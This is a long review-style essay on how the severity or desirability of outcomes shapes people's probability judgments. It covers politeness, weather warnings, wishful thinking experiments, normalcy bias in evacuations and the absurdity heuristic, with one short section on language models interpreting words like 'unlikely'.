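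The researchers asked 810 French adults to imagine their family doctor telling them that they would "possibly" develop insomnia in the coming year, and to imagine the same for deafness. Participants rated how well each percentage from 10% to 100% matched what the doctor believed, and the researchers took the highest-rated percentage as the participant's interpretation of "possibly". Participants then said whether they thought the doctor had used the word because he was unsure or because he wanted to be tactful. About 4% of the population developed each condition in a year. If participants wrongly thought that deafness was rarer, this should have lowered their estimates for deafness and made a severity effect harder to find.

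| | Average reading | Among those who heard uncertainty | Among those who heard tact | Share who heard tact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insomnia | 59% | 57% | 71% | 17% |
| Deafness | 67% | 55% | 74% | 60% |

The eight-point gap between the averages comes almost entirely from the last column. If only 17% of people had thought the doctor was being tactful about deafness, and the readings within each group had stayed the same, the average for deafness would have been 0.17 × 74 + 0.83 × 55, or about 58%, slightly below the figure for insomnia. The 295 people who thought the doctor was unsure about both conditions showed no severity effect, with average readings of 57% for insomnia and 56% for deafness.

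Another explanation is possible because participants gave their numbers before they explained the doctor's choice of words. Someone who had put the chance of deafness at 80% for some other reason, perhaps fear, would then have found "possibly" an odd word for it, and tact would have been the obvious explanation. In that case, the high numbers led people to report tact, and the 295 people without a severity effect were those whom severity had not influenced. An experiment could settle this by telling some participants in advance that the doctor is always blunt.

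Bonnefon and Villejoubert also removed 131 people who considered insomnia worse news than deafness. Removing them is reasonable, since the prediction depends on which condition the patient finds worse, but it means the averages describe only people who shared the researchers' view.

If the politeness account is correct, the higher readings may not be a mistake, because the phrase and the diagnosis are both evidence of what the doctor thinks. When doctors do soften bad news, "possibly deaf" signals a higher probability than "possibly sleepless", and a patient who allows for this is reasoning well. The patient is mistaken only if the doctor meant the word literally.

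The politeness account fits a doctor talking to a patient much better than a climate report. The IPCC is not addressing a particular person whose feelings it might hurt, so readers have little reason to think it calls a disaster "unlikely" out of kindness. Yet Harris and Corner found that people took such words to mean a higher probability for the island that would disappear. The orchard experiments also showed an effect, even though they had no speaker. Politeness may add to the severity effect in personal conversations, but something else has to produce it in these settings.

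### How people word bad news

Listeners can expect tact even when speakers aren't being tactful, so researchers have also studied the speakers. In *Do people really say it is "likely" when they believe it is only "possible"?* (2013), Juanchich and Sirota told people to be informative, tactful or cautious when passing on the probability of a bad outcome. Those told to be tactful or cautious conveyed lower probabilities than those told to be informative. But the instruction to be tactful may have prompted people to understate the probability.

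Sirota and Juanchich (2015), in *A direct and comprehensive test of two postulates of politeness theory*, therefore let people choose their own approach. They asked 132 Americans to tell a friend about a 50% chance that the friend's second-hand car would break down and a 50% chance that the friend's shares would lose value. Participants picked one of seven phrases from "a very small probability" to "quite probable", with "evenly probable" in the middle, and then said what they had been trying to do. In about 42% of cases, it was to be tactful or to avoid blame. The results below combine the two stories.

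| What the speaker was trying to do | Chose a phrase that was too low | Chose "evenly probable" | Chose a phrase that was too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convey the probability (136 cases) | 10% | 56% | 35% |
| Be tactful (69 cases) | 39% | 29% | 32% |
| Be cautious in case they were wrong (41 cases) | 44% | 20% | 37% |

The tactful speakers understated the danger about four times as often as those who just wanted to inform, as the politeness account predicts. Even so, speakers as a whole chose a phrase that was too high more often (34%) than one that was too low (24%), so a listener who always assumed that bad news had been softened would often be wrong. Some of the speakers who chose too high a phrase may use "probable" to mean about 50%. Four others said they exaggerated because it is "better safe than sorry", which fits the idea that people guard against harmful underestimates.

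Doctors' letters are closer to the situation that the politeness account describes. In *Politeness and the communication of uncertainty*, participants played a health specialist and wrote a letter about a diagnosis to either the patient or the patient's family doctor. The letters to patients were longer and contained more words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", but no more hedges such as "possibly" or "maybe". The writers softened bad news by expressing sympathy, without pretending to be less certain. If real specialists do the same, patients who interpret "possibly" as tact will tend to overestimate how likely the specialist thinks the diagnosis is.

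### Weather forecasters in Southeast Asia

In *Severity influences categorical likelihood communications* (2024), Alice Liefgreen and colleagues studied people who issue warnings for a living. Forecasters in many countries now use a World Meteorological Organization chart with four columns for the severity of an impact, from minimal to severe, and four rows for its likelihood, from very low to high. They tick one cell, and its colour, from green to red, determines the warning.

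Because the chart has a separate column for severity, a forecaster can convey that a flood would be terrible without exaggerating how likely it is. In earlier experiments, people could state only a likelihood, so they could urge action only by raising it.

In the first study, 150 people (113 in Indonesia and 37 in the Philippines) read about impacts of heavy rain with a stated probability, such as 30–50%, and ticked a cell in a table with rows for likelihood. The Filipino forecasters chose rows for higher likelihoods when the impacts were more severe, even with the same stated probability, but the Indonesians did not.

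The second study had 213 participants: 84 in Indonesia, 74 in Vietnam, 32 in the Philippines and 23 in Malaysia. Overall, they chose higher likelihood rows for severe impacts than for minor ones, and severity accounted for 17% of the relevant variation (F(1, 206.8) = 42.05, p < .001). This time the effect appeared in Indonesia and Vietnam but was not significant in Malaysia or the Philippines. About 79% of the Vietnamese participants gave higher total ratings for severe impacts, compared with 61% of the Indonesians, 52% of the Malaysians and 47% of the Filipinos.

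So of the two countries that took part in both studies, the Philippines showed the effect only in the first and Indonesia only in the second. Liefgreen and colleagues tentatively suggest that the effect may have been missing in Malaysia and the Philippines because participants there worked in English, which was not their first language. But the Filipinos also used English in the first study. A more likely reason is that the email recruiting Filipino forecasters for the second study included the research questions by mistake, so some of them may have known what the researchers were looking for. That would not explain the change in Indonesia. The Indonesians in the first study had distinguished less sharply between the severity levels than the Filipinos had, which may have hidden an effect there.

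The researchers also compared the rows and columns that forecasters had ticked. In every country and both studies, forecasters who put an impact in a more severe column also tended to put it in a higher likelihood row. This pattern is more consistent than the main result, but it is weaker evidence because one tick sets both ratings. The statistical model for this comparison did not include the stated probability, so a more probable flood may instead have seemed more severe.

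Some of the stated probabilities were deliberately ambiguous. Britain's Met Office defines "very low" as 10–30% and "low" as 30–50%, so a forecaster given "20–40%" could reasonably choose either row. Severity may have mattered mostly in such borderline cases, where choosing the higher row is not clearly an error. This would fit the account based on the unequal consequences of overestimating and underestimating a risk, in which severity has an effect only when there is some uncertainty.

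Rarity, rather than severity, may explain this effect too. Liefgreen and colleagues point out that a forecaster might reasonably call a 40% chance "likely" for an event that usually has a 20% chance, and "unlikely" for one that usually has a 60% chance. But people in the malaria experiment did the opposite, using weaker words where the disease was rarer. The researchers also mention unpublished work in which the severity effect remained when only the consequences of a weather event changed.

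Many forecasters had overstated the likelihood of severe impacts, but few endorsed doing so when asked. When they chose between two warnings for a severe impact, one with the correct likelihood and one with a higher one, only 17% to 19% chose the higher one in Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines, and 32% in Vietnam. What they said they would usually do barely correlated with what they had done earlier (0.03). They may not have noticed that severity was influencing them, although the researchers caution that this part of the study was not well designed to measure self-awareness.

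Severity may also lower probability estimates. A red warning can close schools and roads, so a forecaster may hesitate to issue one and choose a lower likelihood instead.

### Passing a warning from one person to the next

The second study also tested whether forecasters correct for exaggeration when they read other people's warnings. They saw ticks on the chart and estimated the percentage likelihood that each tick implied. They gave higher percentages for severe impacts than for minor ones in the same likelihood row (F(1, 213) = 117.11, p < .001). The effect appeared at all four likelihood levels in Indonesia and Vietnam, at the two higher levels in Malaysia, and at none in the Philippines.

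These forecasters raised the likelihood when they issued warnings and raised it again when they read them. Patt and Schrag would have expected them to lower their estimates when reading, because readers who know that people exaggerate the likelihood of severe events should compensate for it.

The two errors can add up. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 45% chance of a severe flood. The Met Office defines this as "low", but she ticks "medium" to be safe. "Medium" means 50–80%, and a city official takes it to be 70% because the flood would be so bad. He tells the mayor that the likelihood is "high", which means above 80%, and the mayor assumes 90%. The probability has doubled, although nobody moved it by more than one category. If the flood were minor, the forecaster would have ticked "low", and the official and the mayor might both have assumed about 40%.

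*Subjective Probability Increases Across Communication Chains* (Harris, Kau and Liefgreen, 2024) found an increase of this kind and named it the probability escalation effect. The increase must eventually stop, because the scale has a top category and probabilities cannot exceed 100%. It would also depend on how often people translate between words and numbers. An official who forwarded the forecaster's 45% would avoid two translations.

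Passing a probability from person to person can distort it even if severity plays no part. Harris, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *An appropriate verbal probability lexicon for communicating surgical risks*, compared how ear, nose and throat surgeons and members of the public interpreted the ten phrases that surgeons used most often for risks. The public gave systematically higher numbers. They also usually could not come up with a different phrase for each of the low probabilities that surgeons need to convey. If someone uses "very unlikely" for both 1% and 0.1%, the next person can't tell which figure it stands for.

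Listeners don't have to translate a numerical probability, but they may still look for a hidden meaning in it. Sirota and Juanchich, in *To what extent do politeness expectations shape risk perception?* (2012), found that people can treat numerical probabilities as polite understatements too. A patient who hears "30%" from a kind doctor may suspect that the doctor thinks the risk is 50%.

### Language models and the word "unlikely"

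People now also get verbal probabilities from AI systems. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 language models to assign a number from 0 to 100 to each of 11 probability expressions, and compared the answers with averages from earlier studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do, but gave higher numbers for words such as "unlikely" and "likely". For "possible", they averaged about 51, compared with 37 for people.

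The researchers did not attach the expressions to events, so the study cannot show whether language models have a severity effect. It does suggest a mismatch between models and readers that would affect good and bad news alike. If a model uses "unlikely" for a higher probability than its readers have in mind, "side effects are unlikely" will reassure a patient too much, and "recovery is unlikely" will be too discouraging.

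The severity effect in human readers could partly cancel this out for bad news. Suppose a model uses "unlikely" for a 25% chance, while a reader takes the word to mean 18% for a mild side effect and 22% for one that could be fatal. The reader's estimate is then closer to 25% for the more severe side effect. Nobody has tested this combination, and the model's answers about isolated words may not match how it uses them in a conversation about a patient's health.

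## The case that people play down outcomes they do not want

The accounts so far mostly explain why a terrible outcome might seem more likely than a mild one. Wishful thinking would have the opposite effect. It means judging an outcome more probable because one wants it, or less probable because one doesn't, so it would lead people to underestimate the chance of the dangers they fear most.

People may play down outcomes they do not want because worry is unpleasant in itself. A woman waiting for a biopsy result can do nothing to change it. If she can persuade herself that the chance of cancer is 5% when the evidence points to 20%, she will have a better week, and the mistake will do her little harm. Some patients seem to behave this way. Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, cite research on people at risk of Huntington's disease, who tend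 to be optimistic before testing but reluctant to take the test. Their optimism may have other causes, though, so testing this explanation requires experiments that change what people want while keeping the evidence the same.

### Predictions and probabilities

In Pruitt and Hoge's experiment with the two lights, which is early evidence for wishful thinking, people judged a flash more probable the more they stood to gain from it. Some participants gave probabilities, while others predicted which light would flash or placed bets. Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, point out that the stakes affected probabilities less than predictions. The effect on probabilities was 0.55 standard deviations among people with no reward for accuracy, and 0.35, which was not significant, among those who could earn money by being accurate.

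Krizan and Windschitl found the same difference when they combined the results of many experiments. In most of these, people drew from a pack with a known share of marked cards, and a marked card would win or lose them something. When people had to predict whether they would draw a marked card, they were clearly more likely to say yes if it would win them something. The combined odds ratio was 2.26 (95% interval 1.89 to 2.71), about what would result if 60% of people predicted a marked card when it meant a win and 40% when it meant a loss. When people instead gave a probability or rated their confidence, the effect was practically zero, at 0.01 standard deviations (−0.10 to 0.12).

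Wanting an outcome can change what a person predicts without changing how likely they think it is. If half the cards are marked, the evidence favours neither answer, so someone can predict the card they hope for and still think the chance is 50%. The odds ratio was highest for such packs, at 4.26, although the differences between packs were not significant. In *The desirability bias in predictions*, Windschitl, Smith and colleagues later found support for this explanation, which they call biased guessing.

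Bar-Hillel and Budescu (1995), in *The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect*, looked for wishful thinking in judged probabilities and mostly failed to find it. In four experiments, they showed people a grid or a jar of beads in two colours, much like the later orchard task, and asked for the probability of drawing one of the colours. People did not give higher estimates when that colour would win them money than when it would lose them money. In two of the experiments, estimates were slightly higher when the colour would lose them money, as they would be if there were a severity effect for losses.

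Bar-Hillel and Budescu then used short stories, such as one about two firms competing for a contract. Details that made people want one firm to win did not raise their estimates of its chances, though promising them a prize if it won raised the estimates slightly. In the last experiment, people could win a prize if the Dow Jones share index moved by more than 20 points in a week, or if it did not. Which outcome carried the prize made no difference to how probable they thought such a move was, but some comments suggested that a $20 reward for accuracy had led them to answer honestly. Bar-Hillel and Budescu concluded that desires can affect which evidence comes to mind, but not how people judge the evidence once they have it.

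That would explain why Krizan and Windschitl found a small wishful effect (0.20 standard deviations) in experiments on more realistic events, mostly contests between people. Someone who wants a teammate to win a darts match has to think of reasons for and against a win, which isn't necessary when looking at a grid of coloured cells.

### Electric shocks and unclear patterns

Most of these experiments offered people small prizes, which may give them little reason to deceive themselves. Engelmann and colleagues used threats instead. They gave sixty people in an Amsterdam laboratory test shocks to the wrist, adjusting the strength until each person rated it as quite painful. Participants then saw a striped pattern on a screen for 0.15 seconds and said whether it tilted left or right and how confident they were.

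In some trials, a left tilt meant a one-in-three chance of a shock within the next eight seconds and a right tilt meant no shock. In others it was the reverse. The participants' answers did not affect the shocks, and they could win a prize of €1 or €20 for accuracy, so they had no practical reason to favour either tilt. Yet they were right 68.6% of the time when the pattern signalled a possible shock and 72.3% of the time when it signalled no shock. The same kind of gap appeared in three online experiments that replaced the shock with a possible loss of money.

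| Threat | Task | People | Gap in accuracy, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric shock | Judge the tilt of one pattern | 60 | 4.1 (1.6 to 6.6) |
| Loss of £0.10 or £5 | Judge the tilt of one pattern | 221 | 16.5 (13.4 to 19.7) |
| Loss of £1 | Judge the general tilt of eight patterns | 426 | 4.3 (2.8 to 5.8) |
| Loss of £1 | Say whether most of 100 dots are red or blue | 407 | 8.5 (6.4 to 10.5) |

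In their confidence ratings, participants in the shock experiment put the chance that they had seen the shock pattern at 48.6% on average, when it was really 50%. Since only a third of shock patterns led to a shock, this lowered the implied chance of a shock from 16.7% to 16.2%. The effect is smaller than the one in the orchard studies, where the poison raised estimates by about 3.3 points, and is in the opposite direction.

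Biased guessing could have contributed even to these ratings. Participants first chose a tilt and then rated their confidence in that choice from 50% to 100%. Suppose someone has no idea which way the pattern tilted, guesses the safe tilt, and says "55%" because "50%" feels like giving up. The researchers would record a 45% belief in the shock pattern. The online experiments recorded only the choice, the kind of answer Krizan and Windschitl found most open to wishful thinking.

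### How ambiguity and incentives affected the gap

Engelmann and colleagues had expected people to balance comfort against accuracy. Let d be the amount by which someone lowers their belief that they saw the bad pattern. This brings relief worth σqZd, where Z is how bad the shock would be, q is the chance that it follows the bad pattern, and σ is how much the person suffers from waiting for it. It also costs Md²/2 in expected winnings, where M is the prize for accuracy, and λd² in mental effort, where λ is larger when the pattern is clearer. The best compromise is

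d = σqZ / (M + 2λ).

This account therefore predicts that people will deceive themselves more when the threat is worse, and less when the prize is larger or the pattern is clearer. The prediction about clarity was correct in all four experiments. With the shocks, for example, the gap was about 8 points for the hardest patterns and 2.5 for the others.

Larger prizes had less effect. In the first three experiments, multiplying the prize by as much as 200 did not significantly reduce the gap, although people took longer to answer and said that they concentrated more. In the dot task, people had up to 40 seconds and could count the dots. Among those who sometimes did, a larger prize reduced the gap. Money seems to have helped only when it led people to gather better evidence. Engelmann and colleagues therefore suggest that people can deceive themselves freely up to a limit, which depends on how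 clear the evidence is, but cannot go beyond it.

The result most relevant to the severity effect is that raising the possible loss from £0.10 to £5 made people more anxious but widened the gap by only 2.8 points (95% interval −0.9 to 6.4). The experiments are good evidence that people are slow to recognise a bad sign, but not that they are slower when it signals something worse.

In a fifth experiment, 300 people started with £16 and lost £0.50 whenever one of the patterns appeared, while another 300 started with nothing and gained £0.50 whenever one appeared. The possible earnings were the same for both groups. Those facing losses showed a wishful gap of about 14 points. Those facing gains showed a pessimistic gap of about 5 points, perhaps because they were hedging, since correctly saying that they had not seen the winning pattern might at least win them the accuracy bonus. Losses affected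 people's answers differently from gains, as Harris also found, but here the losses seemed less likely rather than more.

Participants who said they were more anxious tended to show a larger wishful gap, although the link was weak. If dread made bad outcomes seem more likely, anxious people should have reported the bad pattern too often.

### Unrealistic optimism about personal risks

People also tend to say that misfortunes are less likely to happen to them than to others. Psychologists call this unrealistic optimism, and most research on it follows a 1980 study by Neil Weinstein. In a typical study, people compare their own chance of a misfortune, such as heart disease, with that of the average person of their age and sex, on a scale from −3 (much less likely) to +3 (much more likely). Some people are at lower risk than average, but the whole population can't be, so an average answer below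 zero looks like a bias.

In 2011 Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn argued that people with no bias could also produce such an average. Harris and colleagues illustrate this with lung cancer, which affects about 6% of people in the UK. Imagine that everyone knows their own future. The 6% who will get the disease answer +3. The other 94% have no risk at all, which is a little less than the average risk of 6%, so they answer −1. The average answer is

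0.06 × 3 + 0.94 × (−1) = −0.76,

even though everyone is right. To bring the average up to zero, the future patients would have to answer almost +16, but the scale stops at +3.

Small samples add to the problem because they are more likely to contain too few future patients than too many. A random sample of 100 people has a 44% chance of containing fewer than six future patients and a 39% chance of containing more than six.

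A third problem arises because people overestimate rare risks. Suppose people think the average person has a 10% risk of a disease, when the true figure is 6%. They also know whether they have a warning sign that appears in 80% of future patients and 20% of everyone else. Those with the sign should put their own risk at 31%, and those without it at 2.7%. Since 23.6% of people have the sign, these estimates average 9.3%. People would seem optimistic because their estimates of their own risk average less than the 10% they give for the average person, but they would be overestimating their risk, which averages 6%.

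If these problems explain the usual finding, people should also seem pessimistic about rare good events. To test this, Harris and colleagues asked 102 female students in Cardiff about 40 life events, on a scale from −5 to +5. The students rated themselves less likely than average to experience both the bad events (−0.32 on average) and the good ones (−0.46), such as marrying a millionaire. Their beliefs about how common each event was accounted for 58% of the variation between events, and their desire for it accounted for nothing more. The students may have thought too much about their own circumstances and too little about other people's, which would produce the same pattern without wishful thinking.

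Harris and colleagues then gave people identical evidence about themselves and others. Students saw a grid of hospital beds, some contaminated with an often fatal virus, and estimated the chance that they, or a student called Sarah, would get a contaminated bed. The estimates for themselves were slightly higher, but not significantly. In two other studies, a player drew four times from a bag of six counters, replacing the counter each time, and lost £5 if the only red one came up. People did not rate their own chance of losing lower than another player's in either study, and in the second they rated it significantly higher.

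These studies are strong evidence against a general feeling of personal immunity, but they would not detect optimism in how people search for evidence, because the students had all the evidence in front of them. Someone estimating their own risk of a heart attack has to decide which relatives and symptoms to think about, and could easily leave out the worrying ones.

### Why some designs find inflation and others deflation

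The orchard studies and the pattern tasks differ in several ways at once, and the £5 draws have something in common with each.

| | Whose loss | Could anyone prevent it? | What people judged | Effect on the bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned orchard | A fictional child's | Probably, her father | The percentage chance of a future event | Seemed more likely |
| Shock and loss patterns | Their own | No | Which pattern they had just seen | Seemed less likely |
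| Draws for £5 | Their own or another player's | No | The percentage chance of a future event | Seemed more likely in one study, with no overall effect in the other |

The hospital study, the £5 draws and the experiment with the dice and the container all used percentages and varied whose loss it was. None found that people played down their own risks. Engelmann and colleagues did not vary who would get the shock, so people might still be quicker to recognise a pattern that signals a shock for somebody else than one that signals a shock for themselves.

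The evidence on control is weaker. Harris found higher estimates when somebody could still act, but the only experiment that varied control and severity together was too small to show that the effect of one depends on the other. The idea that people exaggerate the dangers they can prevent and play down the rest is conjecture. The £5 draws count against it, because players could not avoid them and still did not give lower estimates. Engelmann and colleagues leave to future research whether a chance to avert the shock would reduce wishful thinking.

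The consequences of error may also matter. In the pattern tasks, people lost the same bonus whichever way they were wrong, so they had no reason to favour the bad pattern as a precaution. In the orchard, they could imagine that an underestimate would be worse than an overestimate. Both effects could then be real, with caution outweighing hope when an underestimate would have serious consequences. No experiment has compared the two directly.

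Ambiguity strengthened wishful thinking in all four main pattern experiments, but it does not explain why the orchard studies found the opposite. Participants in those studies were also uncertain, so unclear evidence probably allows either bias.

The most promising explanation is the form of the answer, because biased guessing can more easily affect which pattern people choose than what percentage they give. Krizan and Windschitl's review supports this, but it mostly compares results across different experiments, most of which involved small prizes rather than serious harm.

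A new version of the shock experiment could test several of these explanations together. Participants would estimate the percentage chance that they had seen the shock pattern, without first choosing a tilt. In half the trials, they could then pay a small fee to switch off the shock. If their estimates were above 50% when they could switch it off and below 50% when they could not, control over the shock would explain the difference. Estimates below 50% in both cases would be good evidence of wishful thinking, and estimates of 50% in both would suggest that the original gap came from biased guessing.

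## Normalcy bias and the dismissal of catastrophes that sound absurd

People may also underestimate the probability of a disaster for reasons that, unlike wishful thinking, don't depend on what they want. Disaster researchers use the term normalcy bias for the tendency to expect things to go on as usual despite signs of danger. For example, someone might take a fire alarm for a drill because the last twenty alarms were drills. The absurdity heuristic is the habit of giving a claim a low probability because it sounds strange, as when someone ignores a warning because it sounds like the plot of a film. Both should affect the most extreme outcomes most, since these are the furthest from everyday life, so they could work against the severity effect where the stakes are highest.

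### What people do when a warning arrives

In *Risk perception in fire evacuation behavior revisited*, Kinateder, Kuligowski and colleagues (2015) describe normalcy bias as interpreting warning signs as everyday events, and so underestimating both how likely a disaster is and how bad it would be. They point out that someone who assumes a fire alarm is a drill will usually be right.

The usual evidence for the bias is that people are slow to act. In January 2018, an official alert wrongly warned people in Hawaii of an incoming missile. According to the University of Georgia's *Don't panic*, most respondents to a later survey had looked for more information instead of immediately taking shelter, a response disaster researchers call milling. In February 2005, a mistaken broadcast ordered the evacuation of all of Connecticut. Of the residents who heard it, 63% were only a little concerned or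 not concerned at all, and 1% tried to leave the state.

Both alerts were false, so the people who doubted them were right. Those in Connecticut also had good reasons for doubt, because the broadcast did not say what the danger was or which area it threatened, and nobody else seemed to be leaving. *Milling and Public Warnings* (Wood, Mileti and colleagues, 2017) found that longer messages made people less inclined to search for confirmation. This suggests that people often delay because a warning leaves out something they need to know, rather than because they have decided that nothing will happen.

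World Trade Center survivors' accounts of September 11, 2001 fit this interpretation. In one study that Kinateder and colleagues review, people who had felt a moderate level of risk were more likely to seek information than people who had felt very safe or very unsafe. People who are sure that nothing is wrong have no reason to look for information.

The studies conflict on whether a low sense of risk made people slower to leave the towers. In a survey of 1,444 people, those who had thought the situation serious left with less delay (an odds ratio of 3.78). In another, of 803 people, believing that others were in danger of being killed had no direct link with delay. The researchers collected the answers afterwards, and people who left quickly may remember feeling more afraid than they were. They also asked about danger or seriousness, which can include severity, rather than about probability.

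### Hurricanes and the cost of leaving

*Decision Science Perspectives on Hurricane Vulnerability* (2018) avoids the problem of hindsight. It reports telephone surveys of 2,331 US coastal residents, conducted two or three days before the expected arrival of four hurricanes between 2010 and 2012. For two of these storms, Isaac and Sandy, respondents on average put their chance of experiencing hurricane-force winds at about five times the scientific estimate. If they had assumed that things would go on as usual, their estimates should have been too low.

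Yet only 13% of those in Isaac's path and 17% of those in Sandy's expected any personal harm. The rest were not necessarily underestimating the danger, because most people in a hurricane's path are not injured. Many made a clearer mistake by worrying about the wrong danger. Flooding was the main threat to the people surveyed, but before Hurricane Earl 79% were most concerned about wind and only 6% about flooding. People can overestimate the chance of a storm and still prepare badly because they misunderstand what it will do.

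Before the authorities ordered an evacuation for Hurricane Sandy, almost 60% of people in threatened areas said they would leave. Once the orders came, this fell below 40%. An evacuation order is a sign of greater danger, so it should not have lowered anyone's estimate of the risk. The researchers think the trouble of leaving became more vivid when people had to go. The drop could partly reflect differences between the people who answered at each stage, especially since at most one call in ten led to a completed survey. But it probably didn't happen because the people willing to leave had already gone, since the number at home to answer the phone did not noticeably fall.

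People who judge a disaster equally likely may act differently only because leaving costs some of them more. Suppose two families each think there is a 10% chance that a flood will reach their street, and each would give $5,000 to avoid being there if it did. Leaving is worth $500 to each family. The family that would have to pay $800 for a hotel and lose a day's wages stays, while the family that can stay with a relative inland leaves. An observer might wrongly conclude that the family that stayed did not believe the forecast.

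People give other reasons too. When the researchers asked residents why they had not put up storm shutters, the most common answer was that it was "too soon" (56% for Hurricane Irene and 53% for Isaac). These people expected the storm but thought they had time. Kinateder and colleagues cite a study of hurricane survivors in which 58% had stayed. Some had not considered the hurricane a serious threat, which could mean that they thought harm improbable. Others had avoided thinking about it, or had thought their house was as safe as anywhere else. The National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018) adds that people take time to find their families and prepare.

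Education seems to affect whether people prepare more than whether they evacuate. After a landslide killed 75 people in Hiroshima Prefecture in 2014, the local government began a disaster safety campaign. *Can nudges save lives?* reports that the share of residents who had checked their shelters and evacuation routes rose from 13.2% in 2015 to 57.2% in 2018. When heavy rain came that year, only 0.74% of people evacuated. Many of those who stayed may have been in no danger, but people who have looked up their nearest shelter presumably don't think a disaster is impossible.

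### Looking to others

In an experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley, smoke came under the door of a room where people were waiting. Yudkowsky (2008) writes in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* that 75% of people who were alone reported the smoke. When three ordinary participants were in the room, somebody reported it 38% of the time. When a participant sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, the participant reported it 10% of the time.

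The smoke was the same each time, so the participants' inaction depended on the people with them and not only on a general expectation that all was well. The other people's calm may have led participants to judge a fire less likely, which would be sensible if the others might know something. Or participants may have suspected a fire but feared looking foolish. The experiment recorded what people did, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

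In the hurricane surveys, at most 3% of those who planned to stay gave friends or relatives as their main reason. However, the researchers note that people may not notice this kind of influence or may not want to admit it.

Delay is therefore a poor measure of judged probability. To find out whether normalcy bias lowers people's probability estimates, researchers have to ask for those estimates while the warning is in force and compare them with the best available forecast. The hurricane surveys come closest to doing this, and people's estimates for wind were too high.

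### Never having seen an event

Lack of experience might reduce people's concern about a disaster more directly. In interviews for *Explain the challenges of evacuation in floods*, residents and officials who had been through a catastrophic flood said they had never seen one like it, and the officials had found damage on that scale inconceivable. Yudkowsky cites a 1962 study of flood plains by the geographer Robert Kates, who found that recent floods seemed to set an upper limit on the losses people worried about. Yudkowsky suggests that people may underestimate the risk of human extinction for a similar reason, since nobody has ever seen it happen.

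But someone who has never seen an event does not have to judge it improbable. Suppose a ruinous flood has a 1% chance of happening each year. After 30 years in the town, a resident has a 74% chance (0.99 to the power of 30) of never having seen one. A simple formula for estimating the chance of something that has not yet happened, Laplace's rule of succession, gives

P(flood next year) = 1 / (n + 2)

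after n years without a flood, if every annual rate seemed equally likely at the start. For 30 years, that is 1/32, or about 3%, which is three times too high. The resident might give this answer if asked and still own no sandbags.

Psychologists have found a difference of this kind in choices. People who read the odds of a rare event tend to give it too much weight in their decisions, unless the probability is so close to zero that they treat it as zero. People who learn the odds from experience tend to give the event too little weight. These findings are about the weight an event carries in a choice, which can differ from its judged probability. Greg Barron and Eldad Yechiam found that people overestimated the probability of a rare event while choosing as if it were less likely than it was.

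It is unclear which of these patterns applies to extinction. People have only read or heard about it, as with described odds, but they have also lived their whole lives without it happening. Even if they ignore it when they vote or choose a career, we can't infer from that alone what probability they would state.

### The argument against calling things absurd

The absurdity heuristic concerns belief more directly. Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk and human reasoning, discussed it a year earlier in *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* (2007). He accepts that it is often useful, because most objects do not fall upwards and most people who promise a pot of gold are lying. He thinks it misleads people in three kinds of situation.

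People may know a law that should override their first impression that something is absurd. Anyone who can calculate the forces on a helium balloon should trust the result that it rises, however odd that seems. They may also have good evidence that contradicts a familiar rule. Yudkowsky's example is research finding that extra spending on medicine does not improve health, which people reject because medicine is supposed to cure. Finally, the world may change so much that what seems normal now is a poor guide to what will seem normal later. In 1913, prosecutors accused the inventor Lee de Forest of fraud partly because he had said that radio would soon carry the human voice across the Atlantic.

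Yudkowsky argues that over the last few centuries, people who judged predictions by how absurd they sounded would have done better to say "I don't know", because they ruled out things that later happened. He still thinks some things are impossible, and notes that the surprises of the twentieth century did not violate conservation of energy.

A scoring rule can show when dismissing strange claims does worse than saying "I don't know", treated here as a 50% forecast. Each forecast gets a penalty of −ln(p), where p is the probability assigned to what actually happened. On a yes-or-no question, the penalty for saying 50% is always 0.69. The penalty for saying 1% is 0.01 if the event does not happen and 4.61 if it does. Suppose a sceptic gives ten strange claims a 1% chance each, and one comes true. The sceptic's total penalty is about 4.7, compared with 6.9 for saying 50% every time and 3.3 for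 saying 10%. The sceptic is overconfident but still does better than someone who says "I don't know". At 1%, the sceptic does worse only if more than about 15% of the claims come true. For a sceptic who says one in a million, the threshold is about 5%.

One reader replied to Yudkowsky that absurd-sounding things that did happen are a self-selected sample, since people remember radio and forget the failed predictions. The reader also recalled a list of predictions from 1900, perhaps half of which were close to right. Nobody in the exchange counted how many strange claims came true.

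### When strangeness is fair evidence

Strangeness is evidence against a claim if false claims sound strange more often than true ones do. Suppose that 10% of a magazine's predictions come true, and that 80% of the false ones and 40% of the true ones sound strange. A prediction that sounds strange then has a probability of

(0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 5%,

half of what it would be without that information. If the predictions are about the distant future, true ones may sound strange just as often as false ones. Strangeness then has no effect on the probability, which stays at 10%. So Yudkowsky could be right that strangeness is a bad guide to the next fifty years even if most strange predictions are false.

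The same reader distinguished two easily confused meanings of "absurd." The word can mean that a claim sounds implausible on the surface, which is a reason to lower its probability somewhat, or that its probability is below about one in a thousand. The reader agreed with Yudkowsky that surface implausibility alone could never justify a probability that low for a prediction about the distant future.

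People can also scoff at an idea while giving it a fairly high probability. Yudkowsky mentions that the physicist Enrico Fermi answered "Nuts!" to Leo Szilard's idea that a nuclear chain reaction could make a bomb possible. By Szilard's later account, another physicist asked Fermi how remote the possibility was, and Fermi put it at 10%.

In *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, the blogger Scott Alexander defends having mocked a planned Saudi building as tall as a skyscraper and as long as Ireland. He could have calculated that it would cost ten times its budget. But that argument assumes that the Saudis can't build ten times more cheaply than everyone else, and defending that assumption would mean ruling out secret construction technology. The practical difficulty is that every argument eventually rests on a premise that it seems absurd to question. Alexander suggests checking one's record. If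 a third of the things someone calls 1% likely happen, that person is dismissing things too soon.

Nobody can keep such a record for human extinction. A forecaster could keep one for smaller surprises in the same field, such as new weapons or epidemics, but success with these would not prove that the forecaster judges the largest claims equally well.

### Whether the effect reverses at the extreme

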